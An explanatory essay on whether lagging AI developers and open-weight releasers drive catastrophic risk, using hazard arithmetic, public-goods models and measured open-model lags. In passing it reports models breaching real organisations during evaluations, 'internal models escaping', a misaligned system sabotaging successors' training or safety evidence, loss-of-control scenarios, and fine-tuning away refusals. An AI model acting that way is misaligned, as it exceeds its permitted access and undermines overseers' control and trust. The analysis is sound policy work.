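# Lagging developers and open-weight releasers as the least careful actors in AI

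## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A handful of companies, including the American firms OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A *frontier developer* is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Developers that reach a given level of capability later are *followers*, and the *lag* is the time between the first model at that level and the first follower's model at that level. Some developers keep their models on their own machines and sell access to them, while others put the finished models on the internet for anyone to download, run and change.

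The claim is that the danger of an AI catastrophe may lie with actors behind the frontier, though discussion tends to focus on the frontier developers. Suppose a developer finds in testing that its new model can give real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon or bring down a power grid, and it takes extensive precautions. Within months, other developers have models that can do the same, and some release their models' weights, which gives the capability to many people and firms whom nobody has vetted. If any one of these actors could cause the catastrophe, the weakest precautions among them can matter more than the strongest. The *least careful actor* is whoever contributes most to the total risk because its precautions are weakest for the capability it holds, and different actors can fill this role at different times.

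The argument holds only if three things are true. The capability has to spread faster than anyone can build defences against it. One actor has to be able to cause the harm alone, which is plausible for a pathogen but much less so for a harm that needs a large organisation. And the later holders have to be less careful than the first, which is an empirical question about particular companies and people. Even if all three are true, it doesn't follow that the leaders' care is worthless.

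*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, says the core of the worry is that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish and another can publish a comparable one after hardly any evaluation. Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, makes a related argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. It warns that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument is also convenient for Anthropic, which is a reason to scrutinize it but does not refute it. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, and this collective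 action problem was its main justification for rewriting them.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* makes a blunter version of the claim. The essay criticises a set of defences proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It argues that nearly all of them assume bad actors do not have the model's weights, but that with an open model, bad actors have the weights from the start.

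### Weights, downloads and safeguards

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. *Weights* are the numbers that set those strengths. Developers train a network by showing it an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights until its outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the research by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a file of weights, and anyone who has that file and enough hardware can run the model.

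A *closed model* is one whose weights the developer keeps private. Outsiders use it through an app or send requests from their own software, and the developer's machines do the computing. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a post by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same distinction. Some arrangements fall between the two. OpenAI, for example, has let customers adapt GPT-5 through its service without giving them the weights.

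People often call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. The developer typically withholds the training data and training code, so nobody else can rebuild the model from scratch, and some licences restrict its use. Özcan and colleagues point out that access to the weights matters most for risk, because a person needs the weights to repurpose the model.

The usual way to repurpose a finished model is *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on new examples, generally at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, or a university might adapt one to a language with little presence online. *Distillation* is training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Because it needs an existing teacher, distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can spread frontier capabilities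 to other models. Bengio and colleagues note that this holds even when the teacher is closed. Developers of closed models withhold the weights but sell access to the outputs, which others can use as training data.

*Safeguards* are measures against misuse. Some are in the weights because the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions. Others are outside the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and bans on offending accounts. A closed developer can use both kinds and can repair them when they fail, as they still sometimes do when users rephrase a harmful request or split it into innocent-looking steps. When someone downloads a model, only the safeguards in the weights come with it, and more training can remove those. The person running the model decides whether to filter it, and no company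 monitors how they use it. The developer also can't recall the copies once they have spread.

### The three kinds of actor

"Lagging developers and open releasers" is a loose phrase. It covers actors with quite different powers.

A *closed follower* trains a model that matches what frontier models could do some time ago, and offers it only as a service. In principle it has every tool a frontier developer has. It can filter, monitor, ban a user or withdraw the model. If its precautions are poor, it can improve them after release, and a government with authority over the company can make it do so.

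An *open-weight releaser* has to take its most important precautions before publication, by choosing what goes into the training data, testing how the model behaves after tampering, and deciding whether to publish at all. The reasons for publishing are often commercial. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its model Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model on their own machines, so it could reach many more users than Moonshot could serve.

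A *downstream modifier* is a person or firm that changes a released model and then uses or republishes it. There can be many of them because modifying a model doesn't require the money or expertise needed to train a leading one. Most have ordinary purposes, but some deliberately remove the model's refusals. Others do damage by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard evaluations often failed to flag the change.

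One model can pass through all of these hands quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, gives 16 July 2026 as K3's release date and 27 July as the deadline for releasing its weights. Until the weights were out, Moonshot was in a closed follower's position and could still have withheld them. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* confirms that it released them. From then on, the precautions around each copy depended on whoever was running it.

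### Lagging, publishing and carelessness are different things

It is easy to slide from "behind" to "open" to "reckless". Each can occur without the others.

Moonshot is a follower that appears to have been careful. In October 2026 it introduced a successor model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. According to The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and error, while keeping the model's general coding skill. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending the outer limit of cyber capability through an open release. This sort of precaution remains in the weights after release, although a determined modifier could try to train the missing skill back in. The evidence for the precaution comes from Moonshot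 itself, and nobody independent had verified the results.

The same model also makes the word "follower" hard to apply. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index that combines many tests. A company can be level with the frontier in one ability and well behind in another, so it is safer to describe lags in particular capabilities than to call whole companies lagging. For catastrophic risk, the lags that matter are those in dangerous capabilities.

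Frontier developers publish weights too, and doing so need not be careless. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, its first since 2019. To see how the weights could be misused, it trained versions of the models as an attacker might, and reported that these did not reach the capability level it treats as high-risk.

Frontier developers can also be careless. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, titled an issue of its newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic does not publish its models' weights and was not a lagging developer.

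Some cases combine all the properties, and these make the claim persuasive. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as close behind the leading closed models in capability and far behind them in safety. Establishing how common such cases are requires looking at the record, because it doesn't follow from the meaning of "follower" or "open".

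### Misuse and loss of control

The catastrophes people have in mind are of two kinds, and the claim fits one much better than the other.

*Misuse* means that a person sets out to do harm and an AI system helps. The usual examples are cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make such weapons. The claim applies most naturally to misuse, because some people already intend harm and the risk depends on whether they can find a sufficiently capable model without safeguards. If they can, another developer's safeguards won't stop them, even if those safeguards are excellent.

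*Loss of control* means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. It can happen without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues say the risk depends on whether a system has the necessary capabilities, whether it tends to use them against human control, and whether its setting gives it the opportunity. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems at the time lacked those capabilities. They also found that experts were deeply divided on whether loss of control will ever happen.

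For loss of control, the least careful actor could well be a leading developer. Leading developers have the most capable systems first and use them internally. Anthropic expects the near-term danger of sabotage by a misaligned system, meaning one whose behaviour conflicts with human intentions, to be greatest inside major AI companies, where the system might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Filtering users' requests and banning accounts do little about a model that misbehaves on its own. Limiting what the model can reach and monitoring what it does can help, but a company that is good at one of these two kinds of precaution may be bad at the other.

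The essay on near-future risks lists loss of control among the dangers of open weights. If a system running on a downloaded model went wrong, the model's original developer could not shut it down. Misuse and loss of control can also overlap, since a person might deliberately direct an AI system to escape human control. But an argument about someone who wants to poison people with the help of a downloaded model does not automatically apply to a system that escapes control without anyone intending it.

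### How the worry arose

People have argued for decades about whether to share software openly. The question became more pressing in 2023, when governments at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain declared that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. If so, it mattered who else would soon have the same capabilities. Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models prohibited military use, but a licence restrains only people who intend to follow it. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

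Much of the dispute over open release has been about *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Judging releases this way is fair, because a model that gives an attacker no new help does little harm. Its weakness, which bears directly on followers, is that each releaser can truthfully say the previous release had already done most of the damage. Bengio and colleagues warn that these small increments can add up to a substantial total even if each one looked acceptable.

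In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model comparable on a number of tests to o1, OpenAI's closed reasoning model. Until then it had been easier to assume that downloadable models would stay well behind closed ones. The first International AI Safety Report, published the same month, included a chapter on open-weight models. Governments did not agree on a common response. At the Paris summit in February, 64 signatories, not including the United States and Britain, endorsed open-source AI for the public without addressing the special problems of advanced models.

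By the summer of 2026, strong Chinese open-weight models, once a worry mainly for specialists, had become an issue in trade and foreign policy. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) described an argument in Silicon Valley over whether the United States should prohibit such models as their use spread abroad. The Center for AI Safety noted reports that the White House was considering a ban, and accusations that Chinese companies were taking American capabilities by distillation. It also noted that American companies were using the Chinese models, including several signatories of an open letter on open weights. The Indian Express reported that in October China drafted its own export controls, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities.

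## How risk adds up across developers

If each of several developers could cause a catastrophe on its own, the world avoids one only if every developer avoids causing one. We can therefore use arithmetic to see what must be true for the claim about the least careful actor to hold. Nobody has measured the probabilities involved, so we use illustrative figures to show which assumptions matter most.

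### From one actor to several

Suppose actor i has a probability p_i of causing the catastrophe over some period. Suppose also that the actors are independent, meaning that how one of them fares tells you nothing about the others. The chance that actor i does not cause it is 1 − p_i. The chance that none of them does is the product of these terms, so the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

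where ∏ means "multiply over all the actors". Two developers with probabilities of 10% and 20% give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Simply adding the two would give 30%, because it counts twice the 2% chance that both would have caused the catastrophe. When the probabilities are small, adding them is nearly right.

The total risk P can never be lower than the largest single developer's risk p_i. If one developer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total is at least 20% however careful the others are. The claim is right about this, but the formula doesn't imply that the worst actor supplies most of the risk. Ten developers with a 3% chance each have a combined risk of 26%, which is more than the 20% from the one developer.

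### Adding time

Followers reach a dangerous capability later than frontier developers do, so adding up their risks requires accounting for time. The usual tool is the *hazard rate*, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI development, defines as the monthly chance of a catastrophe, given that none has occurred yet. Adding the monthly rates gives the cumulative hazard, so a rate of 1% a month for a year gives 0.12.

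A cumulative hazard H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), which is about 11% for a hazard of 0.12. To see why, suppose we divide the period into many short intervals. The chance of getting through each one without a catastrophe is slightly below 1, and the product of these chances approaches e^(−H) as the intervals shrink.

Now let actor i reach the capability after a lag L_i and then have a constant hazard rate h_i. By the end of a horizon T it has held the capability for T − L_i years, and (leaving out anyone who arrives after T)

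P = 1 − exp(−Σ h_i (T − L_i))

where Σ means "add over all the actors" and exp(x) is e raised to the power x.

In a made-up example, four frontier developers reach a dangerous capability at the same time, each with a hazard rate of 0.5% a year. One follower reaches it six months later and is ten times as hazardous, at 5% a year. Over a three-year horizon, the frontier developers contribute 4 × 0.005 × 3 = 0.06 and the follower contributes 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.125. The sum is 0.185, so P is about 16.9%, and the follower supplies about 68% of the summed hazard.

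| Change to the example | Frontier hazard | Follower hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.125 | 16.9% |
| Halve all four frontier hazard rates | 0.030 | 0.125 | 14.4% |
| Halve the follower's hazard rate | 0.060 | 0.0625 | 11.5% |
| Double the follower's lag to a year | 0.060 | 0.100 | 14.8% |
| Remove the lag | 0.060 | 0.150 | 18.9% |

In the table, halving one follower's hazard rate reduces risk about twice as much as halving the rates of all four leaders. Even if the leaders became perfectly safe, the follower alone would leave a risk of 11.8%. Still, the leaders account for about a third of the hazard, which is a lot to ignore. The table also leaves out how much effort each reduction would take. A follower with hardly any precautions may be able to halve its hazard easily, or nobody may be able to influence it.

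Each extra month of lag removes only one month of the follower's hazard, about 0.4 percentage points, and after that the follower is as dangerous as it would have been without the delay. Delay helps much more if people use the time to build defences, which would lower the hazard rates. The example doesn't include this effect.

### When a follower outweighs the leaders

The example gives the follower a hazard rate ten times that of a leader. How much worse than a leader does a follower have to be before it contributes more than all the leaders together? Let there be N leaders with the same hazard rate h_C, and one follower with rate h_F and lag L. The follower contributes h_F (T − L) and the leaders contribute N h_C T. The follower's part is larger when

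h_F / h_C > N · T / (T − L)

With four leaders, a three-year horizon and a six-month lag, the right-hand side is 4 × 3 / 2.5 = 4.8. A follower three times as hazardous as a leader would contribute only about 38% of the summed hazard.

The threshold depends on the time horizon. Over one year it is 8, because the follower has the capability for only half of that time. As the horizon lengthens, the lag matters less and the threshold falls towards 4, the number of leaders. In the worked example, the follower's accumulated hazard overtakes the leaders' ten months after the frontier first reaches the capability, and only four months after the follower reaches it.

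The comparison also depends heavily on the number of followers. With M equal followers, the threshold for the group is the same expression divided by M. Ten followers would outweigh the four leaders at a ratio of 0.48, so each could be twice as careful as a leader and they would still contribute more in total. This differs from the claim about the least careful actor because it depends on how many followers there are and could be true even if none of them is careless. Open weights increase the number of actors most, since everyone who downloads the model then has the capability. If a thousand people held a modified model and each had a one in ten thousand chance per year of causing the catastrophe, together they would add a hazard rate of 10% a year, twice that of the follower in the example.

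So the claim about a single careless follower depends on a ratio that nobody knows. Evidence about developers' precautions is relevant, but estimating hazard from precautions takes a good deal of judgement. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* similarly points out that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes.

### Danger that comes with being first

The example assumes that danger builds up steadily while an actor holds a capability, but some danger may come from reaching it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which is about loss of control, distinguishes *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, from *step hazard*, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard grows every month. Developers who advance the frontier face step hazard with no earlier model at that level to learn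 from.

If the example also includes a one-off 10% risk when the frontier first reaches the capability, the total hazard rises by −ln(1 − 0.1), or about 0.105, from 0.185 to 0.290. P rises to about 25%. The follower's share of the hazard falls from 68% to about 43%, even though its own hazard is unchanged.

The frontier also becomes the higher priority. Halving everything it contributes, including the one-off risk, lowers P to 18.6%, while halving the follower's hazard rate lowers it only to 20.4%. In this example, the frontier is the larger contributor whenever the one-off risk is above about 6.3%, even though the follower is ten times as hazardous as any one leader after first arrival. Someone who believes that first arrival is dangerous can therefore accept everything the claim says about careless followers and still reject its conclusion.

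A catastrophe at the frontier can also happen before the follower has had a chance to cause one. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, handles this by weighting each actor's hazard at every moment by the chance that nobody has caused a catastrophe yet:

I_j = ∫ e^(−Λ(t)) λ_j(t) dt

Here λ_j(t) is actor j's hazard rate at time t, Λ(t) is the total hazard accumulated across all actors by time t, and I_j is the probability that actor j causes the first catastrophe. Unlike the actors' separate probabilities, the I_j values add up exactly to P. In the example with the one-off risk, the weighting lowers the follower's share from 43% to about 41%. Without the one-off risk, the change is smaller.

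When hazards are high, timing strongly affects how much risk each developer adds. Gan describes a scenario where a leading country takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. A rival country starts six months behind, learns partly from the leader's progress, and builds up safety knowledge half as fast. If both race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80%, with 67 percentage points coming from the leader and 13 from the follower. The follower is less safe but causes only about a sixth of the catastrophes, mainly because the danger is concentrated near the top of the capability scale and the leader gets there first.

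That result also depends on the danger from both countries ending when one of them finishes development. If the follower goes on to complete its own development, the total risk rises to 99%. Gan acknowledges that this is an assumption and that the numbers are scenario inputs, several of them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

### Risks that move together

The weakest assumption in the arithmetic is that the risks from different developers are independent. Developers use similar methods and much of the same data, and they connect their models to the same tools. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI risks, lists several ways in which many parties could suffer losses at once. For instance, someone might poison training data across all developers or find a *universal jailbreak*, a way past many models' safeguards. Flaws in a protocol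 that nearly every AI agent uses would have a similar effect.

If actors tend to fail together, the chance that at least one fails is lower than if they failed independently. For ten actors that each have a 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 40% if they are independent and 5% if they all fail in exactly the same circumstances. However, a failure everywhere at once could be much harder to recover from.

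Uncertainty about how dangerous the capability is can also correlate the developers' risks. If the capability is equally likely to be harmless or twice as dangerous as the example assumes, the average hazard stays the same, but P falls from 16.9% to 15.5%. The follower still supplies 68% of the hazard if the capability is dangerous, so this kind of correlation changes the total but not the developers' ranking.

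Ranking developers by their share of the total risk is less informative when one developer's actions affect the risk from another. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) warns that attackers might steal a developer's AI software and use it to build more powerful systems without needing a talented workforce of their own. A lagging developer could catch up this way, and the total would count the resulting risk as the thief's, even though better security at the frontier developer would have prevented it. The developer with the largest share is the one most likely to take the last step to catastrophe, but extra care by another developer might prevent more risk.

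Competition also links the actors, because a developer partly chooses its own hazard rate and rivals affect that choice. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models developers who each gain from arriving early but bear only part of the hazard that their speed adds. Gan sets the risk at 75% for three racing developers, and the model then gives 53% for two and 81% for four. In this version, an extra developer adds no hazard of its own, so the whole increase comes from everyone racing harder. In another version, each new developer brings its own hazard. More rivals can then lead each developer to slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. A follower could therefore substantially raise the chance of catastrophe even if another developer causes it.

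However, Clymer and colleagues point out that the spread of a capability can also strengthen defences against misuse and reduce the concentration of power. A new holder of the capability might therefore lower other actors' hazard rates by more than it adds to the total, a possibility the simple formula excludes. They are uncertain about the balance between attack and defence, and they recommend caution once models can rapidly improve themselves to the point of causing extreme catastrophes.

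### Weakest link, total effort and best shot

The summed formula treats each actor as a separate source of danger, so it doesn't account for the fact that a person who intends harm can choose among their models. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in which individual efforts combine to protect a group, and these help show how that choice affects the risk of misuse.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses a city's walls to explain three ways individual efforts can combine to protect a group. If the city's safety depends on the strength of one wall that the builders make together, their total effort matters. This is the *summation* case. If the wall varies in height and attackers come over at the lowest point, the smallest effort matters, which makes it a *weakest-link* case. If there are several walls and only the highest one counts, the largest effort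 matters, which economists call *best shot*. Kovenock and Roberson, who study attacks on networks, trace the term "weakest link" to Hirshleifer's image of a circular island where each resident builds part of the dike and the lowest stretch determines how well everyone is protected from floods.

Misuse comes closest to the weakest-link case, because an attacker needs help from only one model. Kovenock and Roberson quote the IRA's statement after it failed to kill Margaret Thatcher: "We only have to be lucky once." Suppose a would-be attacker has a 2% chance of getting the help he needs from each of four well-guarded models and a 30% chance from a fifth. If he can find the fifth model, his chance is about 30%, and it would stay there even if the four careful developers cut theirs to zero. If the fifth developer improves to 2%, his chance falls to about 2%. This is a stronger version of the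 claim than the summed hazard supports, because extra care at the frontier now achieves nothing instead of a little.

Not all real attackers will seek out the least guarded model. Some will use whatever model they already have, and for them the risks add up across developers as in the summed formula. Others will want something that only the most capable models can do, so a weaker model is no use to them, however badly guarded. Their risk depends on the least guarded model that is capable of the harm.

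The total risk of loss of control is closer to the sum of each developer's risk, because each developer's systems are a separate hazard and no attacker is choosing between developers. A leader that makes its systems safer reduces its part of the total whatever the follower does.

In a best-shot problem, one success can protect everyone. An effective vaccine could do this, as could, more speculatively, a controllable AI system capable of containing the others. If such protection is possible, a leader's exceptional effort could matter far more than the leader's share of the hazard suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* makes a best-shot assumption when it assumes that the first arrival ends the danger, and Gan mentions a defensive intervention as one way this might happen.

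The three cases also create different incentives for effort. In a weakest-link system, nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort, so the agent with the least to gain from safety, relative to its cost, sets the level for all. Varian shows that when agents differ in their costs, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the highest cost in the group tends to rise. In the summation case, adding agents makes the system more reliable, because the group is more likely to include one that can do the work cheaply. If all the agents in a weakest-link system are identical, they choose the right amount of effort on their own.

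Experiments support part of this. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding would be rarest in the weakest-link case and most common in the best-shot case, and their results strongly confirmed this. People match one another's contributions when they can see that any shortfall will hurt everyone. It is less clear whether companies with very different costs and beliefs would do the same.

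For AI, how much precaution is worthwhile for a leading developer depends on which case applies. A leader that thinks of catastrophe as a weakest-link problem can conclude that precautions beyond the follower's level are wasted, which is close to Anthropic's argument for giving up its commitment to pause. That conclusion is reasonable for misuse by people who can switch models, but not for loss of control, where the leader's own systems remain dangerous whatever the follower does. Sandler (2006) applied Hirshleifer's cases to counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons, and likewise found that the policy implications could differ profoundly between cases.

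The right liability rule depends on how the parties' efforts combine. In Varian's summation case, where safety depends on everyone's total effort, the party that can prevent failure most cheaply has the right incentive if it must pay for the harm. Such strict liability does not generally work in the weakest-link case, where safety depends on whoever makes the least effort. A negligence rule does work there. A court sets a standard of care, and only those who fall below it pay.

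### Release decisions and the unilateralist's curse

Publishing a model's weights is a choice that any one developer can make for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study such choices in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine N agents who all want what is best for the world. None of them knows the true value of an action, so each estimates it with some random error and acts only if the estimate shows more good than harm. If the action is harmful and each agent has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

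Suppose ten developers have a model that should stay private, and each has an independent 5% chance of releasing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With twenty developers, it is 64%. If one of the original ten rules out release completely, the chance only drops to 37%. Each of the ten would have to cut its own chance to about 0.5% to bring the chance for the whole group down to 5%.

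Bostrom and colleagues' own example uses harsher assumptions. The action's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the agents' error, so each agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

The agents in this model are unselfish, and their estimates are right on average. Release is still too likely because the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome. So the "least careful" releaser could be a conscientious organisation that happened to make the largest error. Commercial motives, which the model leaves out, would raise the chance of release further.

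One of the paper's historical cases is the publication of how a hydrogen bomb works. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known this, and all four kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was shielding policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether this did more harm than good. They also note that the curse is worse when an action is irreversible, and releasing weights is irreversible.

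Their remedy is a *principle of conformity*, which asks agents in this position to become less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence and deliberate together, or each could correct for the curse without talking to the others, by asking what the action is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful. A sensible bidder at an auction reasons the same way, knowing that the winner is usually the person who most overestimated the prize. In one version of the model, each of four agents should act only if its own estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

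How far this applies to AI is debatable. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history does not support the principle, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. People who defied a consensus have sometimes been right, and a rule restraining all of them would have had drawbacks. The assumption that developers err independently is also doubtful. They read the same research and watch one another, so their errors probably overlap, which would lower the 40%. On the other hand, one release can make the next easier to justify, because its developer can argue that it adds little marginal risk. The model also assumes that a release has the same value whoever makes it, but one developer may have removed dangerous knowledge from its system and another may not have.

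The curse also applies in reverse, when any one agent can block an outcome that needs everyone's cooperation. An agreement among developers not to release a certain kind of model would be one example. The more parties it needed, the greater the chance that one of them would think it a mistake and stay out.

### When only the winner's care counts

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reach an almost opposite view of which developers matter. They model a race to build the first true AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect this probability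 because only the winner builds the AI, so a reckless team that falls behind is harmless in this model.

This is different from the best-shot case. What counts is the care of whoever finishes first, and cutting care is one way to finish first. Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth s × e to it, where e measures how much the teams dislike each other's success, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that event the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

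s = µ / (e · n)

or at s = 1 if the right-hand side is larger than that. With µ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. With enmity at one half, five teams still have a 60% chance of disaster, while two teams choose complete safety.

In this model, followers affect the risk by putting pressure on the leader. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the top team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them. With maximum enmity, a lead of 0.6 gives a 40% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.3 gives 70%. The second team builds nothing dangerous in either case, but the leader is less careful when that team is closer. The risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own.

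The winner-only model fits a world in which the first sufficiently powerful AI system determines the outcome for everyone, whether by disaster or by success. It fits misuse poorly, because being the first developer whose system can help someone build a biological weapon does not stop a second developer's system from giving the same help six months later.

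## How far followers and open models trail the frontier

The worked example assumed that the follower lags by six months. That was a reasonable guess, since measurements put open-weight models three to ten months behind closed ones, with most recent figures between four and seven. The measured lag depends on the test and on what counts as catching up. In the example, a few months either way made little difference to the total risk over several years, but they matter much more to people who have to repair their software before a capability spreads.

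### Computing a lag

The basic way to measure the lag is to take an open model's score on a test and look up when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard AI tests) into one score. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, with 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind.

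Frontier scores rise in steps, so a tiny difference in a model's score can change its measured lag by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released two weeks before Kimi K2.6, scored 149.94, just below the 150.00 that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored in August 2025. Taken literally, these scores put GLM-5.1 eight months behind. With a tenth of a point more, it would have beaten GPT-5, and its lag, then counted from Gemini 3 Pro, would have been under five months. The scores are far too imprecise to support that distinction, since GLM-5.1's uncertainty range runs from 147.6 to 157.1.

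Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. It recalculates the scores many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and the open model counts as level if it wins in at least 5% of them. By this rule, the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 trailed the frontier by an average of four months. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the average rises to six months. Both rules are defensible, but the lenient one is more cautious for someone worried about misuse, because it counts an open model as caught up as soon as it might plausibly be as good.

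Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of about three months for January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The later figure falls within that interval, and the earlier calculation averaged over score levels while the later one averaged over days, so the two figures are weak evidence that the lag has grown. The lag also varied widely around the average. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 only after about 14 months, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

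### Why the lag and the capability gap give different answers

The *capability gap* is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open model on the same date. From January to May 2026, it averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's index, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch estimates that the frontier has gained 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. At those rates, the frontier takes 6.4 to 6.9 months to gain 8 points, well above the headline lag of four months.

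Most of the discrepancy comes from the rule used to decide when an open model has caught up. Under the strict rule, the lag is six months, which is close to what the gap implies. The lag is shorter under the lenient rule because an open model can qualify while still a few points behind, and those points are included in the gap.

Timing explains some of the rest. When Kimi K2.6 was released on 20 April, it was 6.1 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap rose to 7.8 points, but the lag had grown by only three days. New closed models widen the gap immediately, while the lag grows day by day until someone releases a better open model.

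If progress speeds up, the gap in points can grow for years while the lag in months stays the same. A constant lag of four months is worth 5 points when the frontier gains 15 points a year and 10 points when it gains 30. The lag is the better measure of when a particular dangerous capability will reach less careful actors, while the gap is a better indicator of whether defenders using the best closed models will have an advantage over attackers using open ones.

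### The British study of hacking ability

A general index mixes dangerous abilities with harmless ones. Hacking is the best-measured dangerous ability. The most detailed comparison, which AISI published in July 2026, used two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. Eighteen require a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 call for three to ten years and 8 for more than ten. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from four months earlier, in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro,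 from April, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

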